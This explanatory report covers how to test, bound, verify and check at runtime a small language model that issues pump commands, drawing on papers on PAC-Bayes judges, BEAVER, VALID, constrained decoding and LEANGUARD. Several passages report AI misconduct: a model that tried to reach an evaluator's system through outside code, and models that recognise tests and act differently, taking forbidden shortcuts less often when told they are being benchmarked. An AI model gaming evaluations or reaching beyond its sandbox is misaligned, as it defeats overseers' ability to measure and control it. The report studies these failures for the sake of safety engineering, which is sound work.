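*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds the judge's own error rate. It adapts published guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, to new labelled examples. Normally a company must hold back some examples for testing, because a model can fit the quirks of the examples it was trained on. PAC-Bayes theorems let the company use the same examples for both training and testing. An adaptation that takes only a few bits to describe can't memorise much, so if it does well on many examples,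 it will probably do well on new ones. The bound rises with the number of errors on the examples and with the ratio of description length to sample size.

The method therefore depends on making the adaptation very small. For one guard model with 8 billion parameters, Lamb and colleagues cut the adaptation's description from 576 bits to 80 by storing a single scaling factor for all the layers. Across five models and four datasets, the smallest of which had 792 examples, this variant always gave the tightest bound. Standard fine-tuning always gave a bound too loose to rule out any error rate. On the largest dataset, BeaverTails, its adaptations took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. The upper bounds on the compact judges' error rates on that dataset ranged from 16.9% to 22.6%, with 95% confidence. Their measured error rates were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than with standard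 fine-tuning.

A judge that may be wrong in one case out of six is a weak oracle, but the result is real progress for companies with few labels. Companies with more labels can do better with simpler methods. By the paper's formula, an 80-bit adaptation with no errors on 792 examples would have a bound of about 8.4%, while 792 fresh examples without an error would give about 0.4%. The certificate also combines missed failures and false alarms in one number, so if 1% of the handheld's answers are bad, a judge that never flags anything has an error rate of only 1%. Lamb and colleagues add that the guarantee covers one fixed generator with its prompt, decoding settings and distribution of requests. If the pump company rewords the assistant's prompt, it has to certify the judge again.

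### When test requests differ from real ones

All these bounds assume that the tests come from the distribution in which the component will work. Even small differences in the mix of conditions can greatly change the error rate. Suppose the assistant makes 1 error per 5,000 requests in quiet rooms and 1 per 100 beside a running pump. If 1% of the test recordings come from beside a running pump, the average error rate is about 1 in 3,400, well within the limit. If technicians make 10% of their requests there, the rate rises to about 1 in 850, and the product breaches its specification even though the model hasn't changed.

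Correlated samples cause a less visible problem. The company might record 100 requests from each of 30 technicians and treat them as 3,000 independent tests. Suppose 1 technician in 100 has an accent that the assistant always gets wrong. The true failure rate is then at least 1%, but a random group of 30 technicians has a 74% chance of including nobody with that accent, so the company could see no failures in 3,000 tests. For faults that depend on the speaker, the company has only 30 samples, which can only show that fewer than about 9.5% of technicians are affected. The same problem applies to requests recorded at one site, paraphrases of one sentence, and repeated runs of one prompt at temperature zero, which usually give the same answer.

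The remedy is to sample at the level where failures cluster, which for accents means testing more technicians. Collecting ten requests from each of 300 technicians costs more than collecting 100 from each of 30, but it gives much more information about how accents affect the failure rate.

### Benchmarks that measure something else

A component can also pass a test that is well sampled but measures the wrong thing. In the Lumos experiment, the correct answer to the question about a building was always "no", so a model that always answered "no" would score 100% on it without using any information about the road. Feng and colleagues mention further problems with general benchmarks: test questions that leaked into training data, wrong labels, and developers who optimise for the score.

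For the pump assistant, the more basic problem is that a benchmark of general knowledge doesn't measure whether an answer is faithful to a manual. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, faced a similar task with an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform. Zhou lists six kinds of risk, each with its own tests: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after changes, and misuse. Factual errors include leaving out anything a competent expert would consider necessary, so the handheld's missing warnings would count. The framework doesn't include sample sizes, but the arithmetic above applies to each risk separately, so a thousand questions about facts don't help show how often the assistant leaks private data.

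Models can also score well by getting around the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) once set up a test of hacking ability incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model under test wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation system. A pass obtained that way would not have shown the ability the test was meant to measure. A pump assistant that only picks from twelve commands has far fewer ways to get around a test, since it can't run code or reach a network.

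### Models that recognise a test

A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Test results would then be weaker evidence of how often it fails in use, however many samples the company drew. Monitoring the model in use could reveal the difference, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports evidence from pre-release testing that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

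A model can recognise a test without acting on it, as cheema (2026) stresses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 found that in 43% of transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a concrete choice, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. That figure doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

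The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better or worse when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that added one line before a task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while for the previous version it fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single artificial environment. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable situations from real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially raised its success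 rate if the stated purpose was correct and lowered it if the purpose was wrong. These results suggest that what a model infers about a test's purpose matters more than whether it suspects a test.

These results come from large models working on long tasks. So do the results in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) for the open-weight models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are far too big for a handheld. None of these results establish whether a 3-billion-parameter model can recognise a test, let alone change its behaviour because of it.

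The pump company can largely avoid the question for commands. A model can react only to its input, so if the company replays a real technician's recording through the finished handheld, with the same prompt and settings, the model receives the same tokens as it would in use and cannot tell the difference. Test recognition is therefore a case of unrepresentative inputs, and a fairly easy one to prevent for commands. It is harder to prevent in long tasks, because a tester has to build an artificial environment for the model to act in, and any flaw in that environment may reveal the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly lists fixed tests as one method among several, alongside monitoring in use and simulated deployment.

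### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

Tests with no failures don't show how often a very rare failure occurs. If the company has downloaded the model's weights, it can learn more by reading the probability of every command for each request. A request that leads to the wrong command once in 100,000 runs will pass almost any sampled test, but the software can calculate that probability directly. Averaging the probabilities of a wrong command over 3,000 requests gives an estimate of the failure rate even when no test fails. At a temperature of zero, the company can instead record how far the correct command's score is above the next highest, and how often that margin is close to zero.

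This accounts for the randomness in sampling but not for requests missing from the test set. Testers can estimate the effect of those missing requests by extrapolating from the worst cases they have seen. Suppose the highest probability of a wrong command is 1 in 100,000 among 100 requests, 1 in 10,000 among 1,000, and 1 in 1,000 among 10,000. If the pattern continues, the worst of a million requests will have a 1 in 10 chance of producing a wrong command. The 1,000-handheld fleet would probably receive such a request within about three weeks, although the company has never seen one.

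The weakness of extrapolation is that it assumes the unseen failures have the same causes as the near misses. A model that mistakes a passage in a manual for an instruction fails through a different mechanism, and requests without such a passage may show no sign of it. An extrapolated figure is therefore a forecast, without the guarantee of a Clopper-Pearson bound.

Testers can also focus on conditions where they expect failures. Suppose that requests made in loud noise are 1% of real use and the company tests 2,995 of them without a failure. These requests then contribute at most 1% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, to the overall failure rate. To show that the overall rate is as low as 1 in 100,000, the company would also need roughly 300,000 tests of the other 99% of requests without a failure, or a reason other than testing to believe that those requests are safe.

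## Can behaviour be proved instead of sampled?

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. Engineers already prove properties of small neural networks. Existing proofs for language models are narrower, and what they leave out matters a great deal to the pump company.

### Bounding every output over a region

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. To verify it, engineers choose a region of inputs, calculate limits on the network's outputs for that region, and compare the limits with the specification. For the pedestrian detector, the region might contain every picture in which no pixel differs by more than 1% from a given photograph. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is still above the highest possible score for "no pedestrian", the detector gives the right answer for all those pictures.

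Suppose one unit in a network computes max(0, 2a − b), where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its smallest output is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and its largest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. A specification that requires an output of at least 0.4 therefore holds for all values of a and b in these ranges.

Software can pass such intervals from layer to layer quickly, but they become wider than the true range of values. If two units both output a, and a third subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but the interval method treats the two outputs as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. In networks of more than about ten layers, the intervals are usually too wide to prove anything useful. Slower programs, called complete verifiers, split the problem into cases until they either prove the property or find a counterexample.

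### The embedding gap

Every small change to a picture's pixels produces another picture, but there is no sentence partway between "open valve 3" and "open valve 8", so researchers work with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate network assigns to a sentence, ideally so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) drew regions around embedded sentences and tried to prove that a classifier gives the same answer throughout each region.

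They call the main obstacle the embedding gap, meaning that sentences with similar numerical representations don't always have similar meanings. Most points in a region correspond to no sentence, so a proof can cover infinitely many points without covering one new sentence. A region may also contain a sentence with a different meaning. In one of their examples, a language model rephrased a question about whether the other party was human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If both sentences fall in one region, a proof that the classifier gives the whole region the first sentence's label guarantees that it gets the second one wrong.

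The experiments used two datasets. One has 6,800 sentences, half of which ask, or may be asking, whether the user is talking to a machine. The other has 1,417 medical questions and 1,500 other questions, collected from Reddit. The classifier took 30 numbers per sentence, had about 4,200 parameters, and was right on about 94% of test sentences in each dataset. Casadio and colleagues then measured how many regions they could prove, and how many newly generated rewordings fell inside the regions:

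| Region around each sentence | Robot questions: regions proved | Robot questions: rewordings inside | Medical questions: regions proved | Medical questions: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cube (0.005 each way) | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Larger cube (0.05 each way) | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Box fitted around rewordings | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |
| Fitted box, with retraining and a complete verifier | 45.1% | 47.7% | 82.2% | 28.7% |

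The small cubes are easy to prove but nearly useless, since only 10 of 11,209 reworded medical questions fell inside them. The larger cubes contain many more sentences but are almost impossible to prove. The fitted boxes are the main remedy. To make one, the software rewords a sentence several times, embeds all the versions, rotates the data so that the box fits better, and draws the tightest box it can around them. Retraining the classifier on the worst points in each box also helped a lot, whereas just adding the rewordings to the training data mostly lowered the share of regions proved.

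The encouraging figures in the last row overstate what the proofs cover. The share of rewordings inside counts all the boxes, including those the verifier could not prove. The rewordings also came from much the same programs that shaped the boxes, and real users vary their wording in other ways. For the robot questions, one of these programs adds or removes a "not", because "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" is still a question about chatbots. A pump company that did the same would put "open valve 3" and "don't open valve 3" in one box. Finally, the proof starts from the embedding, so it doesn't cover the much larger network that produces it.

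Model size is another obstacle. In the survey by Casadio and colleagues, the largest text networks with proofs of this kind have around a million parameters, and one of the best verifiers can handle image networks of about 10 million. The handheld's model has 3 billion parameters. Randomised smoothing can be used on models with about a billion. It runs a classifier on thousands of randomly altered copies of an input and takes the majority answer, but it provides only a statistical guarantee.

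Generating text also differs from classifying it because the model runs once per token, with a random choice after each run. Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) argue in *BEAVER* that existing verifiers would either fail to scale to this process or produce limits too wide to be informative.

### Following the tree of possible answers

Their alternative, BEAVER, calculates how much of the model's probability for one fixed prompt goes to answers that satisfy a constraint. It doesn't need regions. The possible answers form a tree in which each branch is a next token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. The whole tree is too large to explore, since a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens already gives 22.5 billion two-token sequences. BEAVER therefore explores the most likely parts and keeps a running total of the probability it hasn't examined.

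The constraint must be prefix-closed, which means that once an answer breaks it, no later text can make the answer satisfy it. An example is "The answer never names a valve other than valve 3". BEAVER can then discard a branch and all its continuations at the first forbidden token.

Suppose the technician says "shut valve 3", and the constraint is that the output must not open any valve or move any valve except valve 3. For simplicity, each command name and each number is one token. The probabilities below are shares of the total:

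| Run of the model | Text so far | Probability of each continuation | Bounds on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (none) | CLOSE_VALVE 0.94, OPEN_VALVE 0.03, anything else 0.03 | 0 to 0.97 |
| 2 | CLOSE_VALVE | "3" 0.91, another valve's number 0.01, anything else 0.02 | 0 to 0.96 |
| 3 | CLOSE_VALVE 3 | end of answer 0.90, more text 0.01 | 0.90 to 0.96 |

After three runs, BEAVER has found one complete answer that complies, with a probability of 0.90. It has discarded violating branches with a total probability of 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04, and has yet to explore branches with a total probability of 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.06. The true probability of compliance must therefore lie between 0.90, if all the unexplored answers violate the constraint, and 0.96, if they all comply. Unlike a Clopper-Pearson interval, these bounds have no confidence level, because the calculation doesn't depend on a random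 sample. BEAVER always expands the most probable unfinished text next, so the gap between the bounds tends to close quickly at first. The company can stop at any point and still have valid bounds.

Three runs are enough to show that this request breaks a limit of 1 violation in 1,000, since at least 4% of outputs violate the constraint. Showing that a request meets the limit takes longer, because the combined probability of violating and unexplored outputs must fall to 0.001. The result covers only the constraint as written, which STOP_PUMP would satisfy even though the technician asked for something else.

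Long free-text answers are much harder. A 60-token answer in which each token has a probability of 0.9 has a probability of 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%, so BEAVER would have to complete hundreds of such answers to get a useful lower bound. Some requirements also aren't prefix-closed. For example, almost any unfinished answer breaks the handheld's rule that an answer must include every marked warning. Suresh and colleagues suggest replacing such a rule with the condition that the text can still be completed correctly. The bounds remain valid, but almost any unfinished answer could still be completed with the warnings included, so BEAVER could discard almost nothing early.

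### What BEAVER found

Suresh and colleagues tested four models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. They set the temperature to 1 and allowed 100 model runs per prompt. For comparison, they sampled complete answers and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones, which also gives guaranteed bounds.

The first task was a set of 100 mathematical word problems whose answers are formulas of up to 32 tokens. The oracle was a program that checks whether a formula is equivalent to the correct one. For the 4-billion-parameter model, BEAVER bounded the average probability of a correct answer between 34.3% and 35.6%, while random drawing gave bounds of 34.1% and 43.3%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, BEAVER narrowed the range from 35.6–70.4% to 39.5–43.9%.

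In the other two tasks, the researchers counted a prompt as risky if they could prove that the model would violate the constraint more than 10% of the time. One task tested whether models reveal email addresses from the Enron collection when given the owner's name. BEAVER found 67 risky prompts out of 100 for the smallest model, compared with 15 for random drawing, and the other models gave similar results. The other task had models complete 204 fragments of computer code after an instruction designed to provoke insecure code, with a pattern-matching program as the oracle. BEAVER found 68 risky prompts for the smallest model and 50 for the largest, while random drawing found 9 and 0 respectively.

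The comparison somewhat favours BEAVER, because 100 runs produce only about three full answers of 32 tokens. A developer who can generate a few hundred answers per prompt could detect a 10% violation rate by ordinary sampling, though the bound would be statistical rather than certain.

Bounds calculated at one temperature also don't apply at another. When Suresh and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.33, the number of risky code prompts for the smallest model rose from 68 to 110. The count alone doesn't show whether the model had become more likely to write insecure code or the bounds had become tight enough to reveal it. At a temperature of zero, the tree has only one path, so running the prompt once shows what the model will answer.

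### Searching for rare harmful answers

BEAVER follows the most likely text, which works badly when the dangerous answers are very unlikely. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the same kind of tree but steer the search towards harmful answers. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to a prompt, record the model's internal activations (the numbers its layers compute) for each, and subtract one group's average from the other's. The difference is a direction that tends to go with harmful text. The search then favours unfinished answers that are fairly probable and whose activations are close to that direction.

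Whenever the oracle marks a piece of text as harmful, the software adds that text's exact probability to a running total. This total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm. If the direction is wrong, the search finds less harmful text, but the bound is still valid.

Nazeri and colleagues ran four experiments on Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, the latter with 3 billion parameters. Two prompts asked about an explosive, one about breaking into a wireless network and one about robbing a bank. Each search had a budget of 1,000 tokens, at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 and with the model limited to its 10 or 20 likeliest tokens at each step. Ordinary sampling with the same budget never produced a harmful answer, so its lower bound was always zero. The search found some in all four experiments:

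| Prompt about | Model | Highest lower bound on harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| An explosive, for peaceful use | Phi-4 | 3 in 100 trillion |
| An explosive, for a weapon | Llama 3.2 | 6 in 10 million |
| Breaking into a network | Llama 3.2 | 4 in 100 million |
| Robbing a bank | Llama 3.2 | 1.3 in a million |

These lower bounds can show that a model is risky but not that it is safe. For the weapon prompt at a temperature of 0.8, the proved lower bound was 6 in 10 million and the Clopper-Pearson upper bound was 4.9%, about 80,000 times higher. The lower bounds also can't be used to rank settings by risk, because a bound may be low only because the search missed something. For the network prompt, with the model limited to 10 tokens per step, the bound was lower at a temperature of 0.8 than at 0.6 or 1.0.

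The oracle in the first three experiments was a list of three words or phrases. It would miss a dangerous answer worded differently and flag a harmless one that contained them. Some of the flagged answers about networks began with a warning that such use was illegal.

Nazeri and colleagues conclude that the harmful answers show the model "cannot be certified for safety", but that is true only if the standard allows no chance of harm. Almost any model that picks its words at random has some small chance of producing a forbidden word, and a chance of 3 in 100 trillion would satisfy most limits. The method is more useful for finding faults. In one case it found an unlikely token that, once chosen, led the model to harmful answers. A pump company could search in the same way for a manual passage that leads the model to issue a command to open a valve, then add that passage to its tests.

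### A guarantee for every prompt

The bounds from both tree searches apply to one prompt. An attacker can write a new one, and the company cannot search the tree for every possible prompt. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) prove that the probability of the system giving a particular off-topic answer is below a stated limit, whatever the prompt.

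Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model trained only on text from the permitted subject. The main model proposes an answer to the user's prompt. The software then calculates the probability of that answer under the main model, given the prompt, and under the guide, which never receives the prompt. It accepts the answer only if

main model's probability ≤ 2^(k × N) × guide's probability

where N is the number of tokens in the answer and k sets how strict the check is. If the answer fails, the software asks for another, up to T times, and then declines to answer.

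The proof is short. If an answer fails the check for a given prompt, the system never returns it. If it passes, its probability in each attempt is at most 2^(k × N) times the guide's probability, so over T attempts the system returns it with a probability of at most

T × 2^(k × N) × guide's probability

The limit does not depend on the prompt, so no wording can raise it. For example, with k = 2 and one attempt, if the guide gives a 20-token off-topic answer an average probability of 0.01 per token, the limit is (4 × 0.01)²⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁸. For an answer about pumps with an average of 0.3 per token, the formula gives a number above 1, so it imposes no restriction.

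Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. They set k so that the check wrongly rejected 10% of acceptable answers. For 95% of the off-topic test answers, the limit on the answer's probability was then below 1 in 10 billion. In the medical system, the main model had 8 billion parameters and the guide had 184 million. Strict limits made this system less useful. Its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% without the check to 66.7% when every off-topic test answer had to have a probability below 1 in 100,000, and to 47.7% when the limit was 1 in 10 billion.

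The guarantee limits the chance of each off-topic answer separately, not the chance that the system goes off topic at all. Emde and colleagues say that adding up the limits is impractical because there are too many possible answers. For an example service that handles 10 requests per second and can tolerate one answer per year from a list of unwanted ones, they suggest a limit of about 1 in a billion. But if the list contains 1,000 answers, the combined chance of getting one of them can be up to 1,000 times that limit. The list is also only a sample, so an off-topic answer that isn't on it may have a much higher limit.

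The guide checks only the answer, not the question. Emde and colleagues point out that "Once a year" is a good answer to how often to file a tax return but a terrible one to how often to shower, and a guide trained on tax advice might accept it in both cases. They also expect that a small guide will often fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. This is the main weakness for the handheld, where the dangerous errors are on topic. "Open the bleed valve" and "do not open the bleed valve" would both look like ordinary manual text. VALID would therefore do little to catch a dropped "not", though it could stop a technician from using the assistant for unrelated tasks such as writing poems.

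Later work has used other methods to keep models to a subject. *SCOPE* (2026) calibrates a gate on ordinary requests, then gathers statistical evidence that the gate rejects off-topic ones. The evidence was strongest when the off-topic requests were clearly or moderately different from the permitted ones. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes another gate, which needs only on-topic examples to set up. It warns that such gates may let some off-topic requests through and wrongly reject some groups of users more often than others. Neither gate gives a limit that holds for every possible prompt.

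### What each guarantee covers

| Method | What it proves | Prompts covered | Decoding settings | Oracle | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casadio and colleagues | One class for a whole region | Every sentence whose embedding falls in the region | None, since a classifier doesn't sample | The label given to the region | The classifier's weights |
| Suresh and colleagues | Lower and upper bounds on compliance | One | The temperature used in the calculation | A program that checks a prefix-closed rule | Probabilities of all next tokens |
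| Nazeri and colleagues | A lower bound on harmful output | One | The temperature and token limit used in the search | A word list, classifier or person | Next-token probabilities and internal activations |
| Emde and colleagues | An upper limit on each single answer | All | Those used to calculate the main model's probabilities | The guide, plus a list of off-topic answers | The probability of each proposed answer |

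The bounds in the middle two rows are only as reliable as the oracle. If the company used a judge model to mark free-text answers, BEAVER could at best prove how often the judge would accept them.

A company that uses a model through its developer's service often receives only the finished text, which rules out most of these methods. The pump company has the weights on the device, so it can read every probability and activation. It should take these readings with the same quantized weights, prompt and temperature that technicians will use. At 0.03 seconds per run, 100 runs for each of 3,000 recorded requests would take one handheld about two and a half hours.

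The company may not need bounds for the twelve commands. If the software uses constrained decoding, which lets the model produce only listed commands, and each command can apply to at most 20 valves or pumps, there are at most 240 possible outputs. The company can then calculate the exact probability of each output for every recorded request, but this does not check requests that nobody recorded.

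## How can each output be checked before it takes effect?

Runtime checks apply to every output before it takes effect, so they also cover requests that nobody recorded. On the handheld, software would check each command before it reaches the pump's controller and each answer before the technician sees it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of guard to minimise the need to trust the learned part.

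### A simple checker and a safe fallback

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed for control systems before language models existed. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a much simpler safe controller that typically just halts the equipment or keeps it stable, and a monitor that switches between them. On the handheld, the language model serves as the high-performance controller. The fallback for most commands is to send nothing, leave the pump under its ordinary controller and tell the technician why. Sending nothing is unsafe when a technician needs to stop a pump that is running dry, so the pump also needs a physical stop button whose signal bypasses the model.

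The safety evidence for this design concerns the checker, so the company could replace the model without starting again. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove conditions under which this works. The model must have no other route to the equipment, and the fallback must be safe whenever the checker might need it. The checker's error rate must also cover the whole set of actions it would accept, not each proposal separately, because retries give it more chances to make a mistake. If a checker wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals, and the software asks for a new proposal after each rejection, the chance that it accepts one within ten unsafe proposals is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, if the errors are independent. The company can avoid this problem for commands because there are at most 240 combinations of command and target,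 so software can use the pump's sensors to work out which ones are safe before it looks at the model's choice.

The sensors also limit how reliable the checker can be. If the bleed line has no pressure sensor, the checker cannot tell a pressurised line from a drained one. Wan and colleagues show that in such cases the chance of accepting an unsafe action and the chance of refusing a safe one add up to at least 100%.

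### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents outputs in the wrong form. The company writes a grammar that defines every permitted output. Before the model picks each token, the software sets the probability of any token that would break the grammar to zero and scales up the others to add up to 100%. If the grammar contains only twelve commands and their possible targets, the handheld can't produce a command outside it, such as SHUT_VALVE.

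A model constrained by a grammar can still produce the wrong command. Suppose a technician uses an unusual phrase for closing a valve, and the model assigns 50% probability to SHUT_VALVE, 30% to CLOSE_VALVE and 20% to STOP_PUMP. (For simplicity, each command is one token.) The grammar removes SHUT_VALVE, which raises CLOSE_VALVE to 60% and STOP_PUMP to 40%. This doubles the probability of the correct command, but also that of a wrong command that the pump will carry out. Without the grammar, half the outputs would have failed harmlessly, because the controller cannot execute SHUT_VALVE.

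Tests on small models also show that a grammar can ensure an output has the right structure without making its content correct. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) gave 14 tasks to five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each model produced the required structure in 79% to 100% of its outputs without a grammar, and in all of them with one. One task called for both a web search and an email. The smallest model requested only the search, with or without the grammar. A 1-billion-parameter model requested both, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

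Enforcing a format can also change how many answers are correct. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, had a 1.5-billion-parameter model turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry had a valid structure whether or not the software enforced it, but enforcement roughly halved the number of correct entries. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three larger models on mathematical word problems. The scores varied widely:

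| Measured by | Model | Task | Score with format only requested | Score with format enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chavan | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 14 structured tasks | 87.1% | 94.3% |
| Chavan | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 14 structured tasks | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Ray | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Calendar entries | 91.5% | 48.0% |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models* | Qwen3, 8 billion | Word problems | 95.1% | 93.9% |
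| *Inference for Reasoning Models* | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Word problems | 80.5% | 55.2% |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models* | gpt-oss, 20 billion | Word problems | 79.5% | 75.1% |

The large losses probably come from differences in prompt or layout, not from blocking invalid tokens. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that if the correct answer satisfies the grammar, and the prompt and the model's reasoning don't change, blocking tokens can't make the correct answer less likely. In their tests of eleven open models, constrained decoding matched or beat free decoding when the prompt and expected format were the same. Ray's result fits this explanation. If the model already produced a valid entry every time, a grammar that blocked only invalid entries would have changed almost nothing. Either the grammar also excluded harmless variations, such as different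 spacing or field order, or something else in the set-up differed. Either way, the pump company should run its tests with the same grammar it ships.

The grammar also needs a "no command" option, or the model would have to turn a technician's remark to a colleague into a command. Even with that option, some models act when they shouldn't. *Inference for Reasoning Models* tested models on requests that none of the available functions suited. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters correctly made no call in 91.5% of cases, but Mistral with 7 billion did so in only 46%. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), restricting a 3-billion-parameter model to listed tool names lowered its score on one reliability test from 83.6% to 60.9%, although the list included "None". The paper suggests that the restriction made the model more likely to choose a tool when none was appropriate.

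The delay depends mainly on the software. Chavan found that a program called XGrammar prepared each grammar in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by less than 4%. Another program, Outlines, took 2 to 5 seconds on average to prepare a grammar and slowed most models by 9% to 13%. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports much longer delays, with responses taking 3.6 to 8.2 times as long. The pump company can prepare its one small grammar before the handheld ships. Memory use is small, since marking which of 150,000 tokens are allowed at one point takes 150,000 bits, or about 19 kilobytes. Constraints on meaning take longer to apply. *ChopChop* (2025), which applies them to computer code, adds between tens of milliseconds and about 200 milliseconds per token. An extra 100 milliseconds per token would make a 60-token answer take 6 seconds longer.

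### Rules about the state of the equipment

A rule check can stop a valid command that would be dangerous at that moment. For example, a rule might allow the bleed valve to open only if the pump has stopped, a reading less than a second old shows a pressure below 2 bar, and the technician has confirmed that exact command on the screen. The reading must come from the sensor, not from the model's text, or the model could satisfy the rule just by stating that the pressure is low.

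In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a check of this kind for models that act through software tools. They wrote the rules in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Before each action, the software takes a snapshot of the trusted records and tests the action against rules on what the model may, must or must not do. It refuses the action if any data needed for the test are missing. Rules can also refer to past events, for instance by requiring the model to look up an order before changing it. Sankar and colleagues proved that the software's decisions match the formal meaning of the rules for every possible history of events.

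In a simulated customer service test, five models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters carried out at least 33 forbidden actions without the check and none with it. With feedback from the software on which rule they had broken, the models completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without the check, a difference that could be due to chance.

A second experiment used overly strict rules, which let the models read records but not change them. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time instead of 57.9%, but the models completed only 12.5% of legitimate tasks, down from 53.1%. The check also covered only actions, so attacks whose harm lay in the wording of a reply still succeeded in 30.2% of the customer-service and travel cases.

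The proof does not show that the rules are the right ones. Sankar and colleagues drafted them with a language model and corrected them by hand, and a proof cannot reveal a missing rule. On the handheld, if the technician asks to open valve 3 and the model chooses valve 8, the rules stop the command only if opening valve 8 is unsafe at that moment. A technician who reads the confirmation screen can catch wrong commands that the rules allow.

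A few comparisons take far less time than the 0.03 seconds the handheld needs for one token, though fetching a fresh sensor reading may take longer. It is safer to let the model produce a command and then refuse it if it breaks the rules than to put the rules into the grammar, which would let the model choose only commands that are safe at the time. If the grammar ruled out opening valve 3, the model might open valve 8 instead.

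### Translating text into logic

Free-text answers have no fixed form for such rules to test, but software can translate some of their content into logic. A program called a solver then checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. For example, a manual's rule that the bleed valve must stay shut above 2 bar becomes "if the bleed valve is open, the pressure is at most 2 bar". If an answer tells the technician to open the valve at 3 bar, it becomes "the bleed valve is open and the pressure is 3 bar". The solver finds that the two statements conflict, and the software blocks the answer. Amazon already offers such checks, which *VERAFI* (2025) cites as a practical use of the method.

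The solver's result is certain, but it applies only to the formulas. If the translator leaves out a dangerous sentence, the solver cannot reject it. If the translator adds a "not", the solver will approve the opposite of what the technician reads.

Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, studied how often translations of cloud security rules go wrong. A formula that software will enforce must be at least as strict as the author of the rule intended. On the pump, "isolate the pump before opening the bleed valve" might mean any of these:

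- Cut the power.
- Cut the power and close the inlet.
- Cut the power and close both the inlet and the outlet.

If the manual means the middle version, enforcing the first could allow an accident, while enforcing the last would be safe but would sometimes block legitimate work.

In 20 cases that experts judged, choosing the most common of several translations gave an unsafe formula 25% of the time. Having a model pick the most consistent candidate gave one 10% of the time. Acar and Goldweber use a solver to order the candidates from strict to loose. At each step, a language model judges only whether the extra cases that the looser formula allows would still satisfy the rule. This method made no unsafe choices in the 20 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. Among 152 further statements, they confirmed three unsafe choices, but there may be more because they inspected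 only the cases that a judge model had flagged.

People can review the translated rules before the product ships, but they can't review the translation of each new answer. Translating an answer also adds 1.2 seconds to the technician's wait if the handheld's own model writes a 40-token formula. The solver takes very little time on such a small problem.

### Comparing an answer with the manual

A source check works on ordinary text. It splits the answer into separate claims, and a model estimates whether the manual supports each claim, contradicts it or does neither. The software blocks the answer if there is too little support or too much contradiction.

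Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tested such a check on a public set of questions and source passages. It blocked all 264 answers that contained an inserted contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of 203 unaltered answers. A stricter requirement for support raised the share wrongly blocked to 22.7%. A simpler check that looked only for contradictions caught 97.7% of them and wrongly blocked 4.4% of the unaltered answers. Koomullil had revised the test's hypotheses after earlier rounds, and inserted contradictions may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes. The test also used a cloud model to split the answers into claims, and an offline handheld can't use a cloud model.

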